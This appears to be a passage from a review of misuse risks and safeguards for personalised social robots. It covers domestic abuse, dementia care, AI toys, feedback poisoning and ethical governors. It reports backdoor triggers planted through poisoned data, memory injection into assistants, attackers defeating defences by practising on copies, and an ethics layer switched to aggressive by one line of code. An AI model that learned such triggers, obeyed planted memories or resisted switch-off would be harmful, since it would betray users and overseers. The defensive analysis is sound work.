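The clearest recorded incidents of robots interacting with the public are attacks on the robots. Colledanchise lists several. In 2015 someone in Philadelphia decapitated hitchBOT, a robot that had hitchhiked across Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. A man in Silicon Valley knocked a security robot to the ground, and a group in San Francisco covered another robot in barbecue sauce and wrapped it in a tarpaulin. In Moscow a man hit a robot with a baseball bat while it pleaded for help, and in Osaka three boys beat a humanoid robot in a shopping mall. These attacks were easy to notice and did not depend on what the robots had learned.

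Sinha and colleagues cite a more serious privacy case, in which a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020. They mention it as an example of how someone could steer a robot into recording people in private, but the recording alone doesn't show that anyone steered this one, and a vacuum cleaner isn't a social robot. The case does show that a machine with a camera can capture intimate images in a home during routine operation, so live spying doesn't require personalisation.

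The closest thing to a recorded misuse of personalisation is a case in which Microsoft caught companies trying to plant favourable memories in people's software assistants, not in robots. A fraudster could use the same method, and it could also work on a robot that uses a language model to read its owner's email or summarise web pages.

Experiments fill some of the gap between these incidents and the forecasts. Robots have influenced people, a printed picture has fooled an image-recognition service, and poisoned recordings have given Bühler and Schutera's robot arm a hidden trigger. Each experiment tested one step of a possible crime. To commit a real fraud, an attacker would also have to take over the robot, avoid detection and collect the money, and nobody in these studies had to do all three.

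The lack of recorded frauds involving social robots is only slightly reassuring. The Dawes Centre panel considered what might happen after large-scale deployment, so few cases would be expected before then even if the panel was right.

### Police, states and manufacturers

Brandão's main objection to Europol's forecast is that it discusses criminals who might exploit the weaknesses of home robots, but not police forces that might exploit those weaknesses or even create them. Brandão points to past police misconduct and discriminatory surveillance, and is more worried about police and intelligence agencies than about terrorists.

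According to van der Hoeven, Europol acknowledges that police use of robots raises legal, ethical and accountability questions, and it calls for transparency and meaningful human oversight. But rules for robots that the police own and operate would not necessarily cover secret police access to a robot in somebody's bedroom.

Europol also has an interest in the conclusions. Its forecast recommends more money for training and better access to technology for the police, which may be sensible but is also what a police agency would be expected to recommend. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force*, reports that in June 2026 the European Commission proposed doubling Europol's staff and widening its powers over data, and that rights groups warned of creeping surveillance. The civil-liberties organisation Statewatch has described how police and border forces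 across Europe are already using or investigating artificial intelligence, including facial recognition. None of this is evidence that the police have misused social robots, but it does make it harder to justify a forecast in which only criminals misuse them.

The objection applies less to the wider literature. Colledanchise names nation-states among the possible sponsors of attacks. Oruma and colleagues mention an earlier review that listed manufacturers and the firms that assemble robot systems as sources of threats. Azeem and colleagues quote a list of anticipated misuses that includes workplace surveillance and political oppression alongside fraud, blackmail and physical injury. These mentions are brief, and none comes with a worked example like Colledanchise's on pizza deliveries.

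Part of the reason may be that most of these researchers set out to study crime or security. A police force that reads a robot's memory with a warrant commits no crime, and neither does a manufacturer that uses the data in a way its customers have agreed to, so a list of crimes would leave out both. Another possible reason is that the Dawes Centre meeting included participants from government, law enforcement and industry, who know a lot about how robots might be misused but may be slower to suggest misuse by their own organisations.

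Leaving out manufacturers and authorities matters particularly for personalisation, because they could gain more from it than an ordinary criminal. A hacker may have to break into robots one household at a time, but a manufacturer that keeps user models on its own servers already has all of them. An authority that can compel the manufacturer to hand them over could search every household's models at once for people with a certain routine or visitor. With live cameras alone, it would have to watch and interpret video from every home.

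Postnikoff's list of future attacks includes sales, which suggests that manufacturers could misuse robots in a similar way. For example, a companion robot could offer its owner a more expensive subscription on evenings when its user model indicates that they are lonely. Without the user model, the robot could still make the offer, but it couldn't time it to the owner's loneliness. Robots trained to increase sales might learn to do this without anyone at the company planning it, much as Williams and colleagues' models learned from ratings alone to single out vulnerable users.

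## Misuse in homes, in care and among children

In many homes, the person who sets up a robot is not the person it affects most. One partner may own the account for a robot that watches them both, a daughter may configure a robot for her father, who has dementia, and a toddler has no say in how a talking toy behaves. The robot takes its instructions and much of its feedback from whoever is in charge, and it can be hard to tell from the settings whether that person is kind or cruel.

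A household robot that hears "You don't need to check before opening the door any more" can ask for confirmation on the owner's phone before it obeys. This defence works against strangers, but if the owner is an abusive partner, the request goes to the abuser and helps them keep control of the door.

### How a robot could serve an abuser

*Anticipating the Use of Robots in Domestic Abuse* (Winkle and Mulvihill, 2024) classifies the ways someone could use a robot to abuse a partner. As Azeem and colleagues summarise it, the abuse may be physical, psychological or sexual, and the robot can have three roles. As an avatar, it acts on the abuser's behalf, for example by following a partner from room to room while the abuser is at work. As a tool of surveillance, it records or reports what the partner does. As a cherished object, it is the target, because the abuser can hurt the partner by damaging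 something they love. A safety review that covered only the robot's actions would miss this last kind of abuse.

University of Bristol's *Exploring Robots and Gendered Harm* describes the typology as horizon scanning, or looking for problems before they arrive, so it isn't evidence that people already abuse their partners in these ways. The paper suggests that the typology could also apply to social care and criminal justice. Connected devices that people already own are a more immediate concern. eSafety's *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control*, guidance from Australia's online safety regulator, warns that this kind of abuse can be hard to recognise when the abuser uses ordinary devices and apps. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (IPV stands for intimate partner violence) argued in 2020 that abuse through smart-home devices needs its own analysis, separate from abuse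 through phones and social media.

eSafety also stresses that coercive control builds up through repetition, which makes it difficult for a robot to refuse to take part. "Tell me when she gets home" is a reasonable request from someone cooking dinner. A robot that judged each request separately would find nothing wrong with it, even if the same person had asked every day for a year and also wanted to know who came home with her.

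Personalisation could make the robot more useful to an abuser in all three roles. A robot that has learned the abuser's rules could enforce them unattended, whereas without personalisation the abuser has to be connected to the robot to harass someone through it. A robot that knows the partner's routine could report any departure from it. The more a companion robot has learned about its user, the more that user loses if the abuser resets it, which the abuser could do from a phone without physically damaging the robot.

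### What the account holder controls

Besides watching and speaking through the robot, an abuser who owns the account may be able to set its rules, remove other users and read its memory. Letting the account owner read and delete memories is a sensible privacy feature when only one person uses the account, but in a shared home it could let an abuser read what their partner has confided to the robot or delete records that might have been evidence.

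Feedback gives the abuser another kind of control. In an example with invented numbers, a household robot sometimes reports visitors to the account holder. It estimates how welcome the reports are using the same method as the tutoring robot that underestimated Robin, starting at Beta(1, 1), or 50%. The account holder gives ten reports a thumbs-up, raising the estimate to 11/12, or 92%. The partner doesn't know about the reports and so can't object. If the partner finds out and gives ten thumbs-down, the estimate falls to 11/22, or 50%, but the account holder can raise it again with more ratings. The robot treats the conflict as a difference in taste, like a disagreement about the living room temperature, although the reports are only about the partner.

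Giving each person a separate user model wouldn't stop an abuser from using the robot to watch a partner. The account holder's model could accurately record "likes to know who visits", and the robot would act on that by watching the partner. Learning which raters to trust wouldn't help much either. Hosseini and colleagues' method needs an honest majority, and a couple in which one person is abusive doesn't have one. The abuser might also pressure the partner into giving good ratings. These are inferences from how the learning methods work, not findings from real households.

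### When a care robot misjudges someone

Dementia care can involve some of the same controls. Carers use cameras to check whether the person has fallen or wandered off, and some imagine using robots to stop people going out alone. *Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues, 2021) discusses what could go wrong when such robots personalise themselves. It also points out that people with dementia are especially vulnerable to abuse, neglect and financial exploitation, so a robot can't simply treat a carer's instructions as well meant.

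The researchers build care robots themselves and consider personalisation essential. Spoken reminders can help people in the early stages of dementia but don't work in the late stages, when physical cues and sounds are more suitable. Their robot Spoonbot encourages people with late-stage dementia to eat by using movements they can mimic and their favourite music. In an earlier study the researchers cite, a robot that adjusted the difficulty of a memory game to each person's performance improved their results and enjoyment.

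Kubota and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which the robot fails to adapt, from errors of commission, in which it adapts wrongly. A robot makes an error of omission if it keeps giving spoken reminders to someone who no longer understands them. It makes an error of commission if it stops talking to someone after a few evenings of confusion, although they can still follow speech on most days. Both can damage the person's confidence in their own abilities and may contribute to anxiety or depression. A robot could also cause physical harm by giving advice that suits a person's dementia but ignores another illness.

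A carer could correct some of these errors by supervising the robot, but the robot is there partly because carers are overworked. Relying on automatic alerts is also risky. If the robot fails to recognise agitation, the carer may arrive after the person has come to harm. If it raises too many false alarms, the carer may start to ignore them.

### Preferences that won't hold still

Kubota and colleagues argue that most methods for learning preferences are unsuitable for people with dementia because these methods assume that preferences and abilities stay constant. Many people with dementia become more confused and anxious later in the day, a pattern called sundowning. Suppose someone enjoys conversation on 80% of mornings and 20% of evenings. A robot that ignores the time of day will estimate about 50%, which is wrong for both.

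Keeping separate estimates for mornings and evenings would fix that, but it is harder to judge whether a particular evening is a good one. Suppose the robot starts one conversation each evening and the person enjoys about half of them, with no predictable pattern from day to day. An estimate based on the last 30 evenings has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, but those evenings are on average about two weeks old. An estimate based on the last five is more up to date, but its standard error is about 22 points. The longer record may be good enough to follow a gradual decline, but neither estimate can predict whether the person will enjoy tonight's conversation.

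To do that, the robot would have to assess the person's condition at that moment, which may be difficult. Kubota and colleagues cite evidence that a widely used type of face-analysis software was fairly accurate for older adults without dementia but much less accurate for those with it. A robot that learned from faces could therefore get its least reliable feedback from the people whose needs change most.

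Experimenting is also riskier here. Occasionally setting a hard arithmetic task was a low-risk way to correct a tutoring robot's underestimate of Robin's ability. Playing loud music to someone with severe dementia might distress them, and the robot may be unable to determine how much noise they can tolerate without trying it. PARO, a robotic seal, can reduce stress and pain in people with dementia, but researchers have also associated its use with irritability and hallucinations in people with severe dementia, and with overstimulation in groups.

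A robot could instead learn by watching an experienced carer or therapist, so that it needs to experiment less. But Kubota and colleagues doubt that overworked carers and clinicians have the time to teach it properly, or that they always have the technical knowledge. Without proper teaching, the robot might copy whatever a tired carer does, including mistakes.

### When an accurate user model is the danger

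A robot could harm someone with dementia even if it understood them perfectly. Dementia gradually weakens people's judgement and communication, which makes it harder for them to recognise deception and report it. Kubota and colleagues worry about dark patterns, designs that trick people into doing something they don't want to do. In one of their scenarios, a robot asks someone to buy a sponsor's meal kit and requests their credit card number, which the person readily gives.

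An accurate user model would help such a robot choose which product to promote and when. The robot might also gain trust by resembling a relative or a clinician. Some people with dementia may believe the robot is human, and carers have suggested giving it a familiar face or voice to encourage someone to take medication or go back to bed. The same voice could persuade that person to reveal a password. Kubota and colleagues add that a developer could use the robot's data on a person's needs to make the robot hard to switch off.

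Personalised robots can cause harm even when their developers are honest. A robot that learns someone's likes and dislikes well enough may become better company than the people around them, and they may become distressed if it is taken away. Carers may also trust a personalised robot more and leave the person alone with it for longer. Poor personalisation can also isolate people, by making them lose confidence and withdraw from their family and friends.

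These arguments are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. Kubota and colleagues draw on interviews, earlier studies and experience with online services, and describe dark patterns in robots as largely unexplored. They don't establish how often an accurate user model would lead to exploitation, or whether people with dementia would be easier to exploit through a robot than by telephone.

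### Whose wishes the robot should learn

One carer told researchers about a woman with dementia, diabetes and cancer who felt ill and wanted to eat nothing but popsicles, more than ten a day. She enjoyed them, but they upset her stomach and affected her blood sugar. Carers in the study suggested a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse her requests, so that the carers didn't have to.

The robot would bring the woman popsicles if it learned from her smiles, but refuse to if it learned from the carer's ratings. More data wouldn't resolve this conflict, because both sets of feedback would be accurate. Somebody has to decide whose wishes should count, and by how much.

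Kubota and colleagues consider three ways to share control. The robot could always obey the woman, which respects her freedom but may make her ill. It could overrule her for her own safety, which other researchers have called "a slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics". Or it could leave the decision with her but warn her, explain the risk or try to interest her in something else. They see promise in this last approach, although she might not understand the explanation. They expect that a robot, like a human carer, will usually have to put health and safety first.

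Personalisation would make a robot better at distracting people, because it would know what else they enjoy and how to change the subject. Kubota and colleagues acknowledge that distracting the woman still restricts her autonomy. A salesperson would want the robot to have much the same skill, so a developer who trained a robot to steer people away from popsicles would have to make sure that nobody could use it to get them to buy things.

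The conflict can involve more than two people. In another of their examples, a person with dementia enjoys baking, the carer doesn't want them to use the oven, and a clinician advises against desserts. If the robot learns from all three and somebody gets hurt, it may be hard to say who is responsible. The blame may fall on someone who had little control over the robot, which the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". This could easily happen to a carer who pressed thumbs-up a few times. Kubota and colleagues favour holding researchers and developers responsible.

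Consent is difficult too, because a person who understood and accepted the robot a year ago may no longer understand what it does. Kubota and colleagues cite a proposal to combine the person's own consent, instructions they left in advance and decisions by a relative. They also recommend asking again at intervals and treating signs of distress as a withdrawal of consent. Learning from feedback could undermine this last safeguard. A robot that learns to prevent signs of distress might soothe the person without changing what they objected to, and so suppress the signs that would have counted as withdrawing consent.

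### What tests of AI toys found

Young children are in a similar position, since adults choose their toys and the children may not recognise a bad answer. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026), published in November, describes the BBC's test of two talking toys. One was a plush toy called Doubao, sold online in the UK as My Baby Bunny for £75 and marketed for children as young as three. A reporter asked it questions about where babies come from. When she asked what "sexual" meant, the toy seemed to mishear her, said it couldn't help with "killing you", and told her to call the emergency services. It apologised when she said she hadn't mentioned self-harm.

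The other toy was Grem, which costs $99 and is made by the American company Curio. When asked sensitive questions, such as how to run away from home, it referred the questioner to an adult. This suggests that a toy can handle such questions sensibly, but two toys are too few to show how common either result is. The BBC asked the seller, people in the industry and possible manufacturers who made Doubao, but couldn't find out, so it had nobody to ask about the reply. A parent would have had the same difficulty.

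Other reports from the same month describe different failures. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that a plush bunny marketed for toddlers gave sexualised answers to questions. The bunny was one of at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. This doesn't prove that all 28 are unsafe, but it leaves parents with little information for judging their safety. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) describes a toy that repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. It also reports that 52 members of the British Parliament called for such toys to be taken off sale until someone has proved them safe.

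The balcony case resembles the way users dictated many of Tay's offensive tweets. If a toy will repeat a dangerous sentence, even one that learns nothing, an older child could use it to tell a younger child something that the younger child might not accept from a sibling.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that personalisation was the cause. In the BBC's test, the toy most likely misheard a word, and a safety response meant for people in crisis then worked as designed. A better language model might not have helped if it had received the same wrong word. The opposite mistake could be worse, because a toy that misheard a child in real distress might carry on with a game.

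The BBC's result also doesn't show whether a toy's safeguards weaken over a long conversation. To find out, a tester would have to ask the same questions under different conditions:

| When the tester asks | What a failure that first appears here would suggest |
|---|---|
| In writing, to the language model inside the toy | The model lacks the safeguard |
| Aloud, to a new toy | The toy misheard, or its other software weakened the safeguard |
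| Aloud, after an hour of conversation | The safeguard weakens as the conversation gets longer |
| In a new conversation, after weeks of use | Something the toy stored or learned has changed its behaviour |

The toy might begin to fail only after weeks of use. If the failure stopped when the tester erased the toy's memory, the memory would be the most likely cause. If it continued, the manufacturer might have changed the shared model in the meantime. The tester would need to ask each question many times, because the replies are partly random. With Doubao, even the written test might be impossible, because the tester would need to know which model the toy uses.

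*Is it always watching?* cites a study in a Japanese primary school in which children came to treat a humanoid robot as something like a classmate over several weeks, and a review which found that personalisation helps keep children interested in robots. A toy that remembers a child's pets and friends may therefore hold their attention longer, and a child who is attached to it might take a bad suggestion more seriously. The November tests don't measure these effects of longer use.

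### What prospective owners fear

*Is it always watching?* also asked adults what would worry them about having a social robot at home. In March and April 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 people in the United States who had owned a smart-home device and used an AI chatbot. The researchers described a robot that combined the features of five real products, including personalisation and the ability to map the home. To make the robot seem real, they said they were helping a robot company collect feedback, and revealed the deception afterwards. They didn't mention privacy or security until the last part of the interview, so that people would raise their own concerns first.

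The participants considered seven situations. In four, they imagined buying the robot for themselves, a child, an older adult or the whole household. In the other three, the robot was used for education, medical care or psychological therapy. In education, people worried most about misinformation, and in medical care, they worried about the robot's reliability. They were also concerned about what it could infer from their data, which applies to the user model as well as the camera. Despite these concerns, many were interested in owning one.

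They wanted physical privacy controls and clear signs that the robot was collecting data. A recording light would help everyone in the room, including a partner who can't open the account settings. They also expected American health privacy law to protect data from a robot used for medical purposes, although it currently doesn't. For a child's robot, they wanted complete control over the data and preferred that the robot ask permission each time it used any.

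The parent of a toddler might reasonably want complete control over the child's data, but an abusive person would want the same control over their partner's. The interviews can't show how a child or an older person would feel about someone else having that control, because the participants, whose average age was 46, were imagining robots for other people. The researchers acknowledge that older users in particular might see the benefits and risks very differently.

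## Safeguards inside the learning system

The content of feedback often doesn't show whether the person giving it means well, so designers need other defences. They can add these at several points, from deciding who may teach the robot to setting rules that no lesson should change.

### Who may teach

The simplest defence is to limit what each person can teach the robot according to their role. In a care home, residents might choose what the robot talks about, a physiotherapist might set exercise targets, and only the manufacturer might change how hard the robot can grip. The robot would require a badge, a password or confirmation on a phone before accepting a lesson. This would stop most strangers from teaching it to open the door without checking, though it would somewhat inconvenience everyone else.

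Roles suit explicit feedback better than implicit feedback such as facial expressions, which can't be tied to a password. A robot that learns from faces would first have to recognise whose face it sees, and people whom its sensors often miss would lose their influence over what it learns. Checking a role also only confirms who someone is, not what they intend. The abusive partner who owns the account would pass the check, and so would Colledanchise's nurse, who deliberately teaches a robot to hurt patients. Andriella and colleagues leave open how a robot should protect one member of a household from another.

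In *LEADOR*, Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan (2021) propose that an expert in the robot's field of work, such as a therapist or a fitness instructor, teach the robot while it works with real users. At first the expert chooses everything the robot does, using a tablet. A learning algorithm records each choice and the situation in which it was made, and begins to suggest actions. The expert can let a suggestion go ahead, reject it or pick something else, and these responses train the robot further. Once the expert trusts the robot, it can work alone, though the expert can intervene at any time. The users' behaviour affects the situations the robot meets, but their approval doesn't train it.

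The method comes from two earlier studies with physical robots. In the first, a psychologist taught a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to help children with a game about food chains. After a teaching phase with 25 children, the researchers switched off the learning and let the robot work alone. It acted about as often as it had under supervision and had learned some of the psychologist's timing, such as congratulating a child about two seconds after an animal in the game had eaten.

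In the second study, a fitness instructor taught a Pepper robot to coach ten people through a 27-session running programme. Of the 232 sessions, 151 were used to teach the robot and 32 to test how it coached using what it had learned. In the other 49, the robot followed fixed rules based on the instructor's advice, and it coached worse with these rules than with the instructor's teaching.

This is good evidence that experts can teach a social robot in a real school or gym. It is little evidence about misuse, since nobody tried to mislead either robot. The method also takes a lot of the expert's time and assumes that the expert judges the robot's suggestions correctly. Both experts were still rejecting many suggestions when the teaching ended, yet they rated the robot's behaviour well when it then worked alone. Winkle and colleagues wonder whether the experts would have found fault with the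 rejected actions if they had been unable to reject them. The fitness instructor also came to see Pepper as "more of a colleague than a tool", and may have judged it less strictly as a result.

### What the system accepts

An operator can also limit how much any one person's feedback counts. When a company retrains a shared model, each user's ratings produce an update, a list of changes to the model's parameters. Write gᵢ for the update from user i and ‖gᵢ‖ for its size. Before averaging the updates from n users, the operator shrinks any that exceed a limit C:

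average update = (1/n) Σ gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖)

One account can move the average by at most C/n, however many ratings it sends. Someone with ten accounts can move it ten times as far, so the limit works best where accounts are hard to get, for example if each one needs its own robot. The limit also reduces the influence of honest people who give a lot of feedback, such as a nurse who works beside the robot all day. It slows attackers but doesn't stop them, because the same small push repeated in 30 rounds of training can add up to one 30 times as large, unless honest users rate the same behaviour.

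Another approach, robust aggregation, combines feedback so that a few extreme values can't distort the result. Suppose ten honest users each give a delivery robot 2 out of 10 for passing too close during a fire alarm, and one attacker gives it 10 a hundred times. The average is 9.3. If each account counts only once, the average falls to 2.7, and the median (the middle value) is 2. With nine accounts, the attacker could raise the average to 5.8, but the median would still be 2. With eleven, the attacker's accounts would outnumber the honest users, and the median would rise to 10.

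The median protects the majority's view, whoever the majority are. Feedback from the ten wheelchair users who needed the hospital robot to keep back would have as little effect as an attacker's. Anomaly filters, which discard feedback that looks unusual, have a similar weakness. They might catch a hundred identical ratings from one account, but they might also discard the reactions of someone whose dementia makes their preferences change from morning to evening.

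Systems that learn whom or what to trust have done well in recent tests. Examples include Hosseini and colleagues' method for weighing raters and CAPTURE's quarantine for doubtful claims (both 2026). However, the rater method still needs an honest majority, and CAPTURE lost its advantage when the attacker could practise on a copy. Screening the content of feedback has had mixed results, as the booking assistant's subtler deceptions showed. None of these tests used a physical robot or tried a per-user limit against someone targeting a rare situation, where the limit is likely to be weakest.

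### What the system learns

A robot can't learn the wrong thing about a trait it doesn't model, so Andriella and colleagues advise designers to ask first whether personalisation is necessary. They give the hypothetical example of a robot that provides memory and thinking exercises for older adults with mild cognitive impairment. It would personalise only the difficulty of the exercises, the frequency of reminders and the style of encouragement. Users could choose a different exercise or switch the adaptation off, and therapists would regularly check the user model for mistakes. However, the robot would miss anything useful it might have learned about the rest of a person's life.

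Deliberate exploration can reveal a robot's wrong guesses about the traits it does model, as when the tutoring robot occasionally gave Robin a hard task. But unexpected changes can distress some users, including some autistic children. Andriella and colleagues therefore recommend bounded exploration, in which the robot introduces new things gradually and openly, with help from a carer or clinician where appropriate.

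Making old evidence expire makes a robot's estimate easier to change, but the robot still has to explore, by offering hard tasks, to get new evidence. Robin's robot began with the equivalent of four successes and six failures, an estimate of 0.4. If it halves both numbers after a month, it has two successes and three failures, and the estimate is still 0.4. If Robin then tries five hard tasks and succeeds at three, the estimate rises to (2 + 3) / (5 + 5), or 0.5, the level at which the robot routinely offers hard tasks. Without expiry, this would have taken ten tasks at the same success rate.

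Resetting the user model has a similar weakness, because it restores the robot's starting assumptions. If those came from data about Robin's group, Robin would be back at 0.4. Andriella and colleagues want users to be able to see both what a robot has recorded about them and what it has inferred, so they can dispute one conclusion without erasing everything.

They also want people to be able to pause or override a robot, and suggest that it could learn from these interventions. But someone who silences a medication reminder during a phone call hasn't asked the robot to stop the reminders permanently. If the robot learned from every override, this safety control could become another way to weaken its safety rules.

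Some unfair behaviour will occur even with these precautions, and Andriella and colleagues recommend auditing for it continuously. Hurtado and colleagues describe how a robot that moves among people could audit itself. It would log how close it came to people, how fast it moved and whose path it blocked. Software would sort the log into clusters of similar encounters and measure how strongly each cluster was associated with a protected characteristic, such as gender or disability. If the association exceeded a threshold, the software would raise an alarm or reduce the reward for that behaviour, and the robot would relearn how to move.

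One of their examples shows why a robot may need such an audit even if it already learns from people's reactions. An existing navigation method used a person's gender, distance and familiarity to decide how much space to leave, and its rules never let the robot come close to a woman. The method also learned from people's emotional responses, but this feedback could change only the part that dealt with familiarity, so feedback from women could not have removed the rule. An audit could link the robot's greater distance to gender, and developers could then delete the rule and retrain the robot.

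An audit can show a difference in treatment but not whether it's justified. Hurtado and colleagues accept that a robot should move differently around older people, who tend to walk more slowly, so someone has to decide which differences are justified. The audit may also need sensitive data about passers-by, which the researchers recognise robots will rarely have. They suggest that unusual clusters could trigger a closer look without that data.

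Unfairness to small groups is also hard to detect, because each robot meets few of their members. Suppose a robot blocks 10% of people on foot and 20% of wheelchair users. After meeting 20 wheelchair users, it will have blocked about four. A robot that blocked everyone at the 10% rate would block four or more out of 20 about 13% of the time, so this is weak evidence of unfairness. After 200 meetings, the counts would be about 40 for the unfair robot and 20 for the fair one, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. Pooling the logs of many robots would reveal the unfairness sooner, but it would also mean collecting records of disabled people's movements in one place.

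### What the system never learns

User feedback should not be able to change the most important rules. This is easiest to ensure for physical limits. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers can define a dangerous speed or force precisely, and that methods based on such definitions already give strong assurances for self-driving cars, drones and other robots. It is much harder to write down everything a household robot should know, such as not to leave a blanket on a heater or give a whole blueberry to a one-year-old.

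The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an ethical governor for decisions that a force limit can't cover. This separate component checks each plan before the robot carries it out and blocks any that break a rule. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), which Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory co-wrote, proves mathematically that software of this kind never carries out a plan it has classed as unethical when an ethical one is available, and otherwise picks the least unethical. The guarantee covers only the information the software has, so it would not help a patient whose allergy was missing from the records.

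Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue in *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* that ethical controls will be "dangerously brittle" unless developers build them into the operating system. Ordinary users would then find the controls very hard to alter, but someone who can change the operating system could still alter them.

### A helpful robot turned against its user

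*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) argues that a separate ethical layer can itself become a danger. To protect people, it has to predict what will harm them, and whoever controls it can use the same predictions to cause harm.

They demonstrated this with two Nao robots. A red robot stood in for a person who had to choose between two buttons on the floor, one of which brought a reward and the other a penalty. A blue robot knew which was which. About once a second, its ethical layer considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. It predicted where each action would leave the two robots, then scored the outcome for each of them by its final distance d from the wrong button, in metres:

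q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one that is at least a metre away scores almost 1. The blue robot's behaviour depended on which score its ethical layer tried to maximise:

- **Ethical:** q for the red robot
- **Competitive:** q for the blue robot itself
- **Aggressive:** −q for the red robot

The ethical version waved the red robot towards the correct button whenever it headed for the wrong one. The competitive version went to the correct button itself and got in the red robot's way. The aggressive version pointed to the wrong button when the red robot was about to choose correctly, and did nothing when the red robot was already making a mistake. Changing one line of code switched between these versions.

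Vanderelst and Winfield call this result "hardly surprising". The experiment shows how little an attacker with access to the code would have to change. It doesn't show how easily such a robot could mislead a person, because the red robot always went where the blue one pointed.

They describe three ways this could happen. A manufacturer could build in subtle unethical behaviour to exploit its customers. A user or support engineer could choose unsafe settings, if the robot's ethics were adjustable. Or a hacker could change the rules for a whole fleet, which they consider the most serious risk. They recommend against adjustable ethics settings. By that standard, a robot that revises its ethical constraints in response to ratings is badly designed, because the ratings are another way to adjust those settings.

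Hackers are harder to stop. Designers could encrypt the rules or have the robot check them against a secure server, but someone might steal the keys. They must also decide what happens when the check fails. In the first version of the paper (2016), the robot would shut down, which could leave a patient without help. In the published version, it would carry on without its ethical layer, which could leave the patient without protection.

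The first version advocated ethical robots, but Winfield later changed his mind. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he expressed serious doubts about giving ethical decision-making to robots whose failures could endanger people, such as driverless cars.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains some possible replies, although its eight contributors, including Winfield, were answering a different critique. Adam Poulsen argues that possible misuse is not a good reason to stop the research. He would first make care robots physically safe, then let them make ethical decisions only in situations their designers had defined in advance. Winfield remains sceptical about using such robots in the real world and says they would need tougher testing and closer regulation than other robots.

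Fabio Fossa gives a reason not to rely on physical limits alone. He imagines a seriously ill patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, and a care robot that keeps feeding her without hurting her. The robot is working safely but may be doing something wrong, and its actions would never trigger a force limit.

The objection applies most strongly to layers that predict what will harm someone. A force limit makes no such predictions, so removing it makes a robot more dangerous but doesn't help it target anyone. But a personalised robot already has a user model that an attacker could exploit, even without an ethical layer. For such robots, the experiment is a better argument for protecting the code that scores outcomes than for leaving out the ethical layer. Developers could prove that this code behaves as intended and have the robot check that it is still running the version they tested,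 though someone who controlled both the code and the check could still bypass these safeguards.

### Whether safety rules should vary with the user

A fixed rule may still need to apply differently to different people. A common painkiller is safe for most adults but can be dangerous for someone who takes blood thinners. *PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue for guardrails, or safety checks around an agent, that account for each user's profile and history.

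The system's first component reads the user's past conversations and current request, and builds a profile that covers areas such as health, finances, personality and present mood. It gives each entry a confidence score and is meant to mark anything it can't infer as unknown. A second component uses the profile to score the request's risk from 0 to 100. It then allows the request, allows it with restrictions, refuses it while offering an alternative, or refuses it outright. It also writes a set of safety rules for that user.

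In the second stage, other components apply those rules as the agent works. They check its plan, limit how it uses its tools, revise its answer and control what it saves to memory. These safeguards are meant to catch dangers that build up gradually, such as when an agent encourages an impulsive investor a little more in each conversation and finally makes a reckless trade.

The researchers tested PSG-Agent on about 2,900 requests for which the right decision depended on the user. They wrote 132 themselves and had GPT-4o generate the rest. Four safety experts reviewed a sample of 200 and rated the intended decision as high quality in 86% of them. The table compares PSG-Agent with two existing guardrails and with GPT-4o on its own.

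| System | Correct decisions | Risky requests caught | Refusals that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 58.3% | 15.3% | 92.3% |
| AGrail | 53.3% | 17.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, request only | 61.9% | 24.8% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o, request and chat history | 61.7% | 24.6% | 87.4% |
| PSG-Agent, using GPT-4o | 79.7% | 61.6% | 93.9% |

Giving GPT-4o the chat history made no difference, so the improvement seems to come from turning that history into an explicit profile and rules. PSG-Agent still missed 38% of the risky requests. The comparison also favours PSG-Agent, because the researchers chose requests whose risk depends on the user's profile, while Llama Guard 3 screens for content that would be harmful to anyone. The extra checks also add time and expense.

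Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, make a similar argument about recommendation systems. In their example, someone wants a film for an eight-year-old girl about a woman fighting monsters, but without guns, gore or sudden shocks. *Resident Evil* matches the plot but is unsuitable for the child, so *Coraline* is a better choice. Their system learns to account for such sensitivities, and made up to 96.5% fewer unsuitable recommendations than the system that otherwise gave the best recommendations.

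The first argument against varying the rules from user to user is that the profiles contain errors. When Wu and colleagues checked the profiles that PSG-Agent built, they were right 89% of the time on health and psychological details, 68% on age, gender and marital status, and 61% on personality and emotional state. A guardrail that relies on these profiles may fail to protect some users and needlessly restrict others.

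Profiles can also introduce bias. A personalised guardrail with biases like those Azeem and colleagues measured might refuse to give a disabled person financial advice and label the refusal as protection. The user might never find out that someone else got an answer.

A user could also lie to the agent, for example by claiming to be a doctor to get an answer it would otherwise refuse. The PSG-Agent test did not include such users, because GPT-4o wrote each chat history to match the user's profile. Guo and colleagues found that even true and harmless memories made agents more likely to comply with harmful requests, so a false memory written for that purpose could well do more damage.

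Separating a rule from the facts needed to apply it resolves part of the disagreement. "Don't serve people food that could seriously harm them" is the same rule for everyone, but following it requires knowing who is allergic to peanuts. Sinha and colleagues use peanut allergy as an example of the context that robots will need to understand. Cases where a profile gives someone permission to do what others may not are harder.

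One compromise is to let personal information make a safety rule stricter but never looser. The film scores in Hao and colleagues' test data have this property:

risk = max(general score, trigger)

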